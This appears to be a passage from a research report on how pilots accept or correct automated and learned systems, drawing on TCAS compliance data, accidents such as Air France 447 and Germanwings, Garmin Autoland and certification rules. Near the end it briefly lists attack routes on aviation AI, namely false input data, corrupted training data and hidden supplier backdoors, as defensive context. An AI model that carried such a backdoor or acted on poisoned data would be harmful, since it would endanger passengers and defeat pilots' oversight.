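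If pilots responded to alerts only as often as the alerts were correct, and couldn't tell true alerts from false ones, a detector that caught more errors could prevent fewer. When the detector of wrong decisions described earlier was active in all phases of flight, 9 percent of its alerts were correct. Pilots who responded to 9 percent of the alerts at random would act on about 8 of the 95 correct ones. When the detector was confined to high-risk phases, 54 percent of its alerts were correct, and pilots who responded to 54 percent at random would act on about 31 of the 57 correct ones.

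Experienced operators can do better than this because they have other information. In a study published in 2009, Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Although 45 percent of the alerts were false, they found no evidence that controllers in centres with more false alerts ignored more true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often begun to resolve the conflict before the alert sounded. Pilots might also disregard false alerts safely if they can check each one independently, but a learned system is most valuable when it detects something they can't see.

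### Compliance with TCAS advisories

TCAS provides the best evidence of whether pilots accept a machine's instructions on real flights. Pilots must normally obey its resolution advisories. If we count an advisory as correct whenever the rules require pilots to follow it, the compliance rate roughly measures how often pilots accept correct instructions.

Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data from over nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. Aircraft received one TCAS advisory every 6,567 hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would see one about every eight years. The study compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the speed TCAS had called for.

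| Response to the first advisory | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 18% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% |

The second column includes only advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds. The results for "level off" advisories are especially surprising because designers chose that wording to be clearer than the old one. In about 40 percent of cases, aircraft were still climbing or descending faster instead of slower eight seconds after the advisory.

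Some of these apparent failures may be due to the scoring method. Suppose an aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per minute receives a "climb" advisory, which calls for a climb of 1,500 feet per minute. ICAO's standard response allows the pilot five seconds to react, then assumes an acceleration of 0.25 g, which changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft would be climbing at only about 450 feet per minute, and the original method would score this standard response as too weak. Radar also reports events a few seconds late, and the software that processes its data can misjudge vertical speed.

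*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) corrected the data and added a fairer method, which in that example would accept any climb faster than about 150 feet per minute. It examined 1,176 advisories and still concluded that pilots often failed to follow them correctly. According to FlightGlobal, about half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed after a "climb" or "descend" advisory, even with what the analysis called a "generous" margin. Airline pilots generally did better than cargo, military and business-jet crews. Correct responses increased the vertical distance between the aircraft, and incorrect ones reduced it.

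Pilots themselves report far better compliance. EUROCONTROL received 3,800 responses to a voluntary survey covering the five years to 2017. *TCAS RA Survey*, SKYbrary's summary, reports that pilots did not follow about 11 percent of advisories. A pilot who responded late or too gently may remember complying, and pilots who ignored an advisory may be less willing to answer.

The survey helps explain deliberate refusals, which the radar study did not investigate. In 45 percent of the cases where pilots did not follow an advisory, they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. Under the rules, neither justifies ignoring an advisory. In November 2011, the crew of a Finnair Boeing 757 kept another 757 in sight and continued to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. The other crew had followed their own advisory to descend, which TCAS then reversed to a climb. The Finnair crew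 could not tell by watching the other aircraft what its crew had been instructed to do.

About 38 percent of refusals may have been legitimate, for example because the aircraft was near the ground or the advisory ended before the pilot could respond, so these data don't support a target of 100 percent compliance. They also don't provide a correction rate, because TCAS is rarely wrong in a way that radar could identify. An airline that punished every departure from an advisory might improve acceptance but make pilots less willing to reject a dangerous one.

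### Handover after long monitoring

To correct a system, pilots need situation awareness, an understanding of what the aircraft is doing and will do next. Monitoring reliable automation for hours can weaken this awareness. Stephen Casner's team at NASA tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying the level of automation and introducing failures. Every two minutes, according to Inside Science, the researchers asked whether the pilots were thinking about the task. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Overriding a system depends on these mental skills at least as much as on hand-flying, because a pilot has to recognise that the system is wrong before taking over.

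*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) estimates that being startled disrupts a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. An approach takes about 40 seconds from 500 feet to touchdown, so if a system handed over the landing at 500 feet, the pilot might have only 20 seconds left to understand the problem and climb away.

Crews differ widely in how well they recover from failures. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities Regarding System Failures*, ten crews faced an unexpected failure in a full flight simulator. Those who showed better knowledge of the automation, use of procedures and teamwork performed significantly better. The study had only ten crews and didn't randomly assign them to training, so it can't show how much training would have helped the others.

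Air France 447 is the best-known failed handover. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 en route from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots flying while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

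The stall warning was right, but the pilots did not act on it. Its design also made it harder to believe. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack data as invalid and silenced the warning, though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning returned, which can teach a pilot that lowering the nose is a mistake.

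French investigators concluded that the crew probably never understood that the aircraft had stalled. They also cited a lack of training in hand-flying at high altitude and in handling unreliable airspeed. Long monitoring may have contributed, but one accident isn't enough to separate its effect from those of surprise, training and the design of the warning. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control.

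The accident is relevant to learned systems because they could hand over control just as suddenly and in equally unusual conditions. But the autopilot on flight 447 was conventional, with logic for detecting unreliable airspeed data, and it disconnected. A learned controller outside its operational design domain might keep flying without raising an alarm, leaving the pilot to discover the problem. Flight 447 provides little evidence of how often that would happen or how well pilots would respond.

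### Reduced crews and AI assistants

A second pilot can check both the first pilot and the automation. Randall Bailey and colleagues at NASA, working with the FAA, compared two-pilot crews with reduced crews and single pilots in a motion simulator, during normal flights and system failures. They presented the results in 2017 in *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations*. Pilots working alone reported a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews, and rated safety and performance as significantly worse. However, pilots overcame the failures in every crew arrangement.

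The ratings and the outcomes measure different things, because pilots can save a simulated flight while having too little attention left to notice another problem. The simulator had an ordinary flight deck with no AI assistant, so the experiment measured the gap an assistant would have to fill but did not test whether one could fill it.

A 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter comes closer to the disagreement in this report because it measured what qualified pilots did with a learned system. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator with a neural-network aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail require different recoveries, so bad advice could lead to a stall. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence continually updated. Those who saw the updates had significantly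 fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. But this was one narrow aid with an informative confidence display, and the result would not apply to a system that remained 99 percent confident outside its domain.

Newer projects have more ambitious assistants. The European HAIKU project has built prototypes and simulations for licensed pilots. One of its assistants directs a startled single pilot to the most important instruments, and another helps a crew choose an alternative airport, weighing factors such as fuel, runway length and passengers' connections. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* draws up 165 design requirements and tries them on three HAIKU prototypes. It judges the requirements by whether they give design teams useful new insights, not by whether pilots catch an assistant's mistakes. It also rules out language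 models such as ChatGPT for these roles, partly because they invent answers, so it doesn't help in assessing language-model copilots.

The HARMONY project intends to use flight simulators and trained pilots to study how trust, workload and performance change over time. Its 2026 talk, *Using System-dynamic Models for investigating Human-AI Teaming in the Flight Deck*, calls much of the existing literature descriptive and offers a first diagram of how the factors might affect one another. The diagram is a hypothesis to be tested.

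Expert opinion is useful mainly for finding questions to test. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), three specialists judged how AI assistants might affect each item on a safety culture questionnaire. They identified possible harms and benefits, but three people's predictions can't establish how a crew would behave at 500 feet.

### When the pair does worse than its better member

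Research outside aviation suggests that adding a person to a good AI system doesn't necessarily improve it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

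The average combines two very different sets of results. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on classifying images of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the combination 69 percent.

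The two rates explain why this can happen. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the pilot alone is right in 95 percent of decisions, and the system is right in 99 percent inside its domain and 70 percent outside it.

| Pilot's behaviour | Acceptance rate | Correction rate | Pair right inside the domain | Pair right outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the system | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
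| Always obeys | 100% | 0% | 99% | 70% |
| Behaves like Skitka's students | 94% | 35% | 93% | 76% |
| Usually recognises which advice is wrong | 99.5% | 95% | 99.5% | 98% |

A pilot who behaved like the students would make the system's results worse inside its domain, because they would reject more good advice than bad. Outside the domain, this pilot would improve on the system but do much worse than a pilot who ignored it. Inside the domain, even a pilot who corrected 95 percent of the system's mistakes would have to accept more than 99 percent of its good advice for the pair to do better than the system alone. Outside it, that pilot would need to accept only about 60 percent of the good advice.

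The meta-analysis's results may not carry over directly to airline crews, because most of its tasks had little in common with flying, and pilots train for years, practise emergencies regularly and follow set procedures. Its comparison also favours the AI whenever the AI is more accurate on the test cases, but a regulator can't assume that the AI will meet only similar cases in service. A crew using an advisory system should first be compared with a crew working alone. The meta-analysis is more encouraging on that comparison, though its average result can't be relied on for rare emergencies.

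### What improves the two rates

Teaching people about automation bias has reduced some errors but not others. In another experiment, Skitka assigned 144 students to work alone or in pairs. Some learned about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. They resisted 57 percent of the wrong instructions, compared with 36 percent for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many events when the aid failed to alert them. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Adding a second person didn't help either, even though both were responsible for monitoring.

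That last result is weak evidence against having a second pilot, because two students with no shared procedures don't represent an airline crew well. But Skitka reports that pilots in a related simulator study also showed automation bias when they worked in pairs. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots used to cockpits with electronic displays. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors, though those who already felt accountable checked the automation more often. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the usual remedies, training and new procedures, don't address every cause of apparent over-reliance.

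| Remedy | Participants | Effect on correcting a wrong system | Effect on accepting a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training about automation bias | Students | Resisted 57% of wrong instructions instead of 36%; missed as many events | Not reported |
| Instruction or prompt to verify | Students | No significant effect | Not reported |
| Imposed accountability | Pilots | No significant effect | Not reported |
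| Updated confidence display | Instructor pilots | More likely to reverse a failing response | Not reported separately; fewer stalls overall |
| Explanations | Volunteers on text tasks | Accepted more wrong advice | Accepted more right advice |

In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, an AI helped people judge reviews and answer reasoning questions. Its explanations made people more likely to accept its advice, whether or not it was right, and did not make the person and AI together more accurate. Vaccaro and her colleagues also found that neither explanations nor confidence figures significantly affected whether people and AI together did better than the better of the two alone. These results don't contradict the icing experiment, where pilots could see the confidence change and watch how the aircraft responded. An explanation that gives the captain something to check, such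 as the age of the runway report, may work better than one that only sounds convincing, but its designers would have to test it with both right and wrong advice.

The remedies for poor TCAS compliance mostly aim to get pilots to accept its advisories. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add the fairer scoring method to its flight-data dashboard in 2025 so participating airlines could monitor their crews' responses. Airbus promotes its autopilot function for flying advisories, and a version in which the pilot flies them using steering guidance from the flight director. Flying advisories automatically could improve acceptance without changing pilots' judgement, but the autopilot would also follow a wrong advisory unless the pilot intervened.

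Practice in disagreeing has the least direct evidence. In the survey of TCAS training, pilots whose instructors didn't warn them that an advisory was coming tended to react better on real flights. But this is an association in self-reported data, and better airlines may have both better training and better pilots. Instructors could test whether surprise helps by giving one group unannounced simulator sessions with a learned adviser that is occasionally wrong, training another group in the ordinary way, and comparing how often each follows wrong advice and rejects right advice. The adviser should usually be right, because if every surprise involved bad advice, pilots might learn to reject the system.

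## Whether the pilot should always have the last word

A pilot who recognises that a system is wrong also needs the authority to stop it. Pilots' associations want pilots to have that authority in every situation. The objections concern a few situations in which a pilot can't use it or might use it to do harm.

### The pilots' associations' case

In their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA) want an AI system to present options, never a single fixed outcome, and to show how it selected them and how confident it is. The pilot would choose one option or none, and would start any action. The pilot must also be able to override any automation that uses the AI system's output.

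These conditions would rule out every system above level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, including one that acts unless the pilot vetoes it in time. They would also rule out EASA's Level 2B, at which the system makes some decisions itself. Read literally, they would even rule out an advisory system that recommends only a go-around, because one recommendation isn't a set of options, although a captain at 200 feet would have no time to compare a list.

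The associations argue that people can use experience and intuition in situations nobody planned for, whereas an AI system at the edge of its operational design domain may stop giving answers or give a made-up one without warning. This fits the earlier example, in which the pilot was usually right in disagreements outside the domain. But the system was usually right inside it, so the argument doesn't show that the pilot should always have the last word.

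Their other main argument holds even if the pilot is not the better judge. In August 2025, the European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* described the pilot as the "safety conscience" of air transport, who puts safety ahead of commercial pressure. Suppose an airline configures a learned adviser to save fuel, and the adviser recommends a route close to a storm. A captain who had to follow it would be taking orders from managers who are not on board. This is a good reason to let pilots refuse risky advice, but a weaker reason to let them refuse a go-around, because a go-around is the more cautious action and costs the airline money.

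### Authority and blame

As long as pilots are accountable for the outcome, ECA and IFALPA want them to have the control, understanding and authority to match. They warn that sharing decisions with an AI system could make it unclear who is liable, and that pilots might then act to protect themselves.

Fear of blame could lead a captain to follow advice that is probably wrong. If wrongly following the system's advice and wrongly rejecting it do equal harm, a captain who cares only about the outcome should reject the advice whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. But if the captain expects three times as much blame for wrongly rejecting the advice as for wrongly following it, a captain who wants to minimise blame should reject it only when at least 75 percent sure that it is wrong, and so would still follow it when 70 percent sure.

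Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator with little real control can take the blame for a system's failure, which protects the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the crash of Air France 447.

An override button can make this worse. After an accident, a lawyer can point out that the pilot could have pressed it, even if the pilot had only three seconds to decide and was given no explanation. ECA and IFALPA want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what the system showed the pilot, which would help establish whether the pilot could realistically have used the override.

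Another remedy is to hold other people accountable. In a World Economic Forum opinion article, *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that accountability should follow the whole chain of decisions, including those of the designer, manufacturer, operator and regulator. Many people in aviation seem to agree. In *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, Berlenga (2025) reports on an EASA survey of 231 aviation professionals that closed in January 2024. In a scenario about working with an AI system in air traffic control, respondents assigned 39 percent of the accountability to the organisation that deployed the system and 6 percent to the human user. For responsibility, the figures were 34 and 13 percent.

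The survey also included a case close to the disagreement at 500 feet, in which an AI system takes over and starts a go-around by itself. Respondents rated their acceptance of it at 4.27 out of 7 on average, slightly above the midpoint of 4. Its average across comfort, trust and acceptance was 4.46, compared with 4.4 for all eight cases. Berlenga interprets the result as difficulty in taking a position, but an average near the middle could also come from a split between firm supporters and firm opponents. Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74 percent) rejected at least one of the eight cases, although the summary gives the share as two thirds.

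Respondents chose whether to answer and had to have some link to AI, and 76 percent worked directly with AI-based systems, so these figures do not measure what pilots think. Respondents agreed most about regulation, which at least 80 percent wanted in every case where the survey included a question about it.

### When the pilot can't or shouldn't decide

If a person has too little time to react, giving the pilot the last word means nobody acts. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighters is the clearest example. Incapacitation is also a relatively easy case, because an unconscious pilot gives no commands for a system to overrule.

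A disoriented pilot is awake but gives the wrong commands. In cloud, the inner ear can make a steepening turn feel like level flight, and a pilot who trusts that feeling may pull the aircraft into a tighter spiral. If that pilot can override the AI, they could cancel the only correct command.

Deliberate harm by a pilot is the hardest case. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The autopilot flew the aircraft down for about ten minutes until it hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that the co-pilot had acted deliberately.

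An autopilot that refused to descend below the terrain would have blocked the method he used. But he could have disconnected it and flown into the mountain by hand, so stopping him would also have required a limit on manual commands. That limit would have to stop a determined pilot, so it would also stop a pilot with a good reason to exceed it.

The reinforced cockpit door shows a risk of systems that no pilot can override. Airlines fitted these doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out. Crew outside could enter an emergency code, but the person inside could block it. The designers had assumed that the threat would be outside, so when the attacker was inside, the door protected the attacker. A system that no pilot can override depends on a similar assumption, that the pilot may be dangerous but the system will not be.

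### How Garmin Autoland takes over

Garmin Autoland lands an aircraft by itself when the pilot appears to be incapacitated. It works from timers, databases and programmed rules and is not a learned system. It was first certified in May 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026).

Anyone on board can start it by pressing a button. It can also start by itself in three situations:

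- **Inactivity.** On the King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, a message appears if nobody has touched the Garmin controls for 20 minutes, according to King Air Magazine. After another minute it turns amber and a chime sounds. Thirty seconds later it turns red and Autoland begins.
- **Erratic flying.** The system first levels the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds, as the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains. If there is no response, it takes over.
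- **Loss of cabin pressure.** The autopilot turns the aircraft and descends, by default to 15,000 feet. Autoland then starts unless the pilot has switched off the descent mode.

The pilot can cancel Emergency Autoland at any time by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button or the autopilot button on the panel. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), the system also waits before it begins to manoeuvre, for up to 10 seconds after someone activates it with a button and 2 minutes after it activates automatically, so that people can stop an accidental activation.

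Autoland then announces the emergency by radio and flies straight and level for 25 seconds while controllers move other traffic. It chooses an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within fuel range if that is shorter, flies a satellite-guided approach, lands and brakes to a stop. It can't go around if something is blocking the runway, and it doesn't follow TCAS advisories or controllers' instructions. It doesn't receive braking reports, so it would have even less information about a wet runway than the captain in the running example.

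These limitations are tolerable if the aircraft would otherwise crash, but they would be serious if Autoland took over from a competent pilot. How good a system has to be before it takes control therefore depends on how well the aircraft would be flown without it.

### The first emergency use

Autoland's first use in an emergency involved competent pilots. On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the plane there safely.

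The crew were conscious throughout and chose not to cancel Autoland. Thurber, in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as explaining that the aircraft was in cloud and ice over mountains and the crew didn't know why it had lost pressure. The operator said they monitored the system and were ready to take back control if it malfunctioned. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* carries the same account.

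The pilots therefore had the last word, and they chose to let the system continue. But the operator described the system as "binary (all-or-nothing)". The crew could not correct its transmissions while letting it fly, and it repeatedly announced "pilot incapacitation". A controller told another pilot that the King Air had no radio, and the airport closed to other traffic. EASA's Objective HF-03 addresses this kind of error by providing for a pilot to correct a system's representation of the situation.

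The false announcement did little harm because the crew agreed with the manoeuvre and could have stopped it with one button. The evidence about the crew's reasoning comes from the operator, which has an interest in how people see the flight. The FAA confirmed only that the pilot lost communication with controllers and that the emergency system activated, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that the US accident investigation agency was still deciding whether to investigate.

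Daleo reports that this was still the only recorded real-world activation ten months later. One success in one attempt is almost no evidence of how often the system would succeed, and Autoland has not yet rescued an aircraft whose pilot was actually unconscious.

### Telling an unfit pilot from one who is right

Autoland checks whether the pilot responds but doesn't evaluate the pilot's decisions. AOPA's *Hands off* describes a cockpit message that reads "Are you alert?" A pilot who is flying oddly for a good reason can answer by touching a button, but so can one who is disoriented, hostile, or confused from lack of oxygen. To detect a pilot in one of those last three states, a system would have to interpret what the pilot is doing.

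| What the system can detect | Dangerous explanation | Sound explanation | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control inputs for a long time | Pilot is unconscious | Pilot is monitoring a quiet cruise | Response to a message |
| Rapid descent and no reply to the radio | Deliberate crash | Crew is dealing with smoke or a loss of pressure | Cabin pressure; whether the descent stops at a safe altitude |
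| Descent towards a place with no runway | Disorientation or deliberate crash | Crew is ditching after losing its engines | Engine thrust |
| Pilot cancels repeated warnings | Confusion | A sensor is faulty | An independent sensor |

The extra evidence helps in each case, but some of it arrives late. A crew descending after a loss of pressure and a pilot heading for the ground may look alike until the aircraft passes the altitude where the crew would level off.

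Sensors that measure a pilot's heart rate, eye movements or brain activity might help detect incapacitation. ECA and IFALPA want participation to be voluntary and oppose using the data for surveillance or punishment. In EASA's survey, such monitoring scored only 3.86 out of 7 for trust. Without this data, a system would have to rely more on the pilot's control inputs, which may make false takeovers more likely. Even good data would not show what a pilot intends, because a captain handling an emergency and a pilot planning a crash may both have a racing heart.

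Hostile pilots are also so rare that nearly every accusation would be false. Suppose one flight in 100 million has a hostile pilot, and a detector catches every one but wrongly flags one in a million other flights. Over 100 million flights, it would take control from 1 hostile pilot and about 100 innocent ones. If each correct takeover prevented a crash, the system would still save lives on balance as long as fewer than 1 in 100 false takeovers caused a similar crash.

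That is harder than it may seem. Autoland-type systems can already land an aircraft, but many false takeovers would happen during fires, engine failures and sensor faults, when a pilot's actions look strangest and the system is least likely to cope. A computer might have taken control from the crew that landed on the Hudson and headed for a runway the aircraft could not reach.

If pilots could cancel a takeover by the AI, an innocent pilot could regain control, but so could a hostile one. Requiring a second person to confirm the cancellation would help distinguish between them if another pilot were present. If the second person were on the ground, the aircraft would need a fast and secure radio link during the emergency.

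That link would give attackers another way in. ECA and IFALPA list several that already exist for AI systems, including false input data, corrupted training data and hidden backdoors from suppliers, and they want pilots to be able to override the system as one of the safeguards. If pilots couldn't cancel a takeover, an attacker who could trigger one wouldn't need an accomplice in the cockpit. A backdoor in shared software could also affect many aircraft on the same day, while a hostile pilot can destroy only one.

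These differences favour limited exceptions to the pilot's final authority. A system can reasonably take over from a pilot who doesn't respond, provided that the pilot can cancel the takeover after recovering. It can also reasonably act when the pilot has too little time to react and sensors can measure the danger reliably. Disorientation justifies a takeover only when the case is as clear as an imminent collision with the ground. A system that stops hostile pilots and that nobody on board can cancel would be hard to justify while the risks of false takeovers and cyberattacks remain unmeasured.

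### When one pilot remains

A second pilot is a safeguard in most of these cases. The other pilot can notice that a colleague is unconscious or confused, ask why the aircraft is descending, and take over. After the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times.

The second pilot also helps settle disagreements with a learned system by providing evidence that a lone pilot wouldn't have. In the earlier example, a captain who disagreed with the system inside its domain had a 16 percent chance of being right. Suppose a first officer, who is also right in 95 percent of decisions and makes independent errors, then gives an opinion. If the first officer agrees with the captain, the captain's chance of being right rises to 78 percent. If the first officer agrees with the system, it falls to 1 percent. Two pilots who read the same instruments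 won't be fully independent, so the real effect would be smaller.

Manufacturers have proposed two ways of reducing the crew on large airliners. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), one pilot flies during part of the cruise while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations (SiPOs), the aircraft has only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA commissioned a study of whether either could be as safe as flying with two pilots. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) covers eMCOs, drawing on interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments.

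The resting pilot is a much weaker safeguard than one at the controls. The planned rest periods would last 120 to 150 minutes, while the short rests that pilots may take in their seats today last at most 45. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, and the pilot then needs a briefing. In one experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin made an error in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned.

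Crews did respond equally well to an engine fire whether or not one pilot had been resting, although they said it was difficult to work as a team again afterwards. The experiments had few participants, and Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how well new cockpit systems would support the pilot because the manufacturers had not provided details. They concluded that, for several kinds of emergency, equivalent safety would require a system or procedure to replace the second pilot's cross-check. They named detecting incapacitation, including mental health problems, among the main challenges.

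The study concluded that equivalent safety between one pilot and two "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpit designs, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The conclusion rests on missing evidence, and a future cockpit could change it. The pilots' associations welcomed the result but also noted that it could change. A statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* calls it "not a final verdict" and warns against compromising safety for "commercial convenience". FLYER attributes the response to the European Cockpit Association.

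According to Rutten and colleagues, manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that advanced systems, new procedures and training could make up for the missing pilot. Airbus will probably continue its research, according to AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025).

AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA wants cockpits to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide autonomous backups before it reconsiders single-pilot operations. With only one pilot on board, an autonomous backup has to be able to take control without that pilot's approval, because the pilot may be unconscious. The associations' demand that a human always have final authority therefore depends heavily on their other demand, for two pilots in the cockpit.

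## What certification rules require

Neither Europe nor the United States has a binding aviation rule written for a co-pilot built with machine learning. A manufacturer that applied today to put one in an airliner would still have to meet the general rules for large aeroplanes, which are Part 25 of the US regulations and EASA's certification specifications, CS-25. The two share most of their numbering and apply to equipment regardless of how it was built. Several of their provisions are already relevant to what happens when a pilot and a machine disagree.

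### Rules that already touch disagreement

Section 25.1302 requires the manufacturer to show that trained pilots can safely perform every task that the crew's equipment is intended for. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task.

A model that always gives the same output for the same input can still be unpredictable to a pilot. Suppose the adviser recommends a go-around whenever it estimates more than a 1 percent chance of running off the runway, and gusts move the estimate between 0.9 and 1.1 percent. The advice would switch on and off repeatedly. Engineers could fix this by withdrawing the advice only when the estimate falls below 0.5 percent. It is much harder to help pilots anticipate how the model will respond to unfamiliar conditions.

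As far as practicable, the equipment must also help the crew manage errors designers can reasonably expect in service. Following wrong advice is surely one of them, since nearly all the pilots in the simulated flights to San Francisco shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The requirement excludes errors a pilot commits with malicious intent, so it does not call for protection against someone like the Germanwings co-pilot.

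Section 25.1322 governs alerts. Advice to go around needs an immediate response, so it would probably count as a warning, the most urgent of three categories, and would have to reach the crew through at least two senses. The section also requires designers to prevent unnecessary alerts, but doesn't specify how many are acceptable. A detector whose alerts were right 9 percent of the time would be hard to defend. An alert must disappear when its cause does. This is simple to determine for low oil pressure, but when the cause is an estimated probability, the manufacturer has to define when the condition ends.

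Under section 25.1329, each pilot must have a quick way to disconnect the autopilot, and the autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew overpowers it through the controls. Such a hazard arose at Nagoya, where the autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilot pushed it down. A learned system acting as the autopilot would have to yield to the pilot without leaving the aircraft badly out of trim. The rule would not have prevented the MCAS accidents, because it concerns the autopilot and MCAS worked only in manual flight. A learned system that adjusted the trim while the pilot flew by hand could also fall outside the rule.

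Section 25.1309 contains the failure limits described in the background to this report. The FAA revised it in 2024, partly to tighten the treatment of failures that stay hidden until something else goes wrong. Run-time monitors are prone to such failures because they rarely have to act. As with the backup in the background example, if an independent monitor had a one in 1,000 chance of hidden failure, the learned controller could issue no more than about one catastrophic command per million flight hours and still meet the limit. The developer would therefore need strong evidence about the controller too.

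A system that held a climb against the captain's command would conflict with the requirement that the crew be able to intervene. The manufacturer could still apply for certification, because the regulator can write special conditions for design features that existing rules don't cover. These conditions bind the manufacturer for that design. The FAA wrote special conditions for the hard limits on Airbus aircraft.

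### How safety assessments count on the pilot

A safety assessment may assume that the crew will correct a failure, and this assumption can lower the failure's severity class. For example, an unwanted nose-down movement that would destroy the aircraft if left uncorrected is catastrophic, but it may be classed as only major if the analyst assumes that the pilot will correct it promptly. The permitted probability then rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and the assurance level may fall from A to C.

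Boeing relied on this reasoning for the 737 MAX when it classed an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as major. According to the 2020 report of the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, Boeing's internal documents gave a typical pilot reaction time of about four seconds. They also stated that a reaction slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from flying too fast.

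MCAS would have moved the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees if the pilot took four seconds to respond, and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten.

In a 2019 report on these assumptions, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the stabiliser movement alone, without simulating the false sensor reading that could cause it. In the accidents, the crews had to find the cause of the movement among several alarms. The board recommended that manufacturers consider the combined effect of all the alerts a failure could produce, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the crew were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong.

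An average reaction time is a poor basis for this kind of credit. Suppose pilots typically respond in four seconds but 5 percent take longer than ten, which is too slow to prevent a catastrophe. Counting on the pilot reduces the rate of catastrophe by a factor of 20, but reclassifying the failure from catastrophic to major relaxes the limit on its probability by a factor of 10,000. To justify the change, no more than one crew in 10,000 could be too slow, and a simulator test with a few dozen pilots cannot establish that.

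Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Lawmakers told the FAA to require safety assessments for significant changes to an existing airliner design. These assessments must use "realistic pilot response times" and consider effects on the whole aircraft. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that changes the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. This requirement would clearly cover a learned system that started a go-around by itself.

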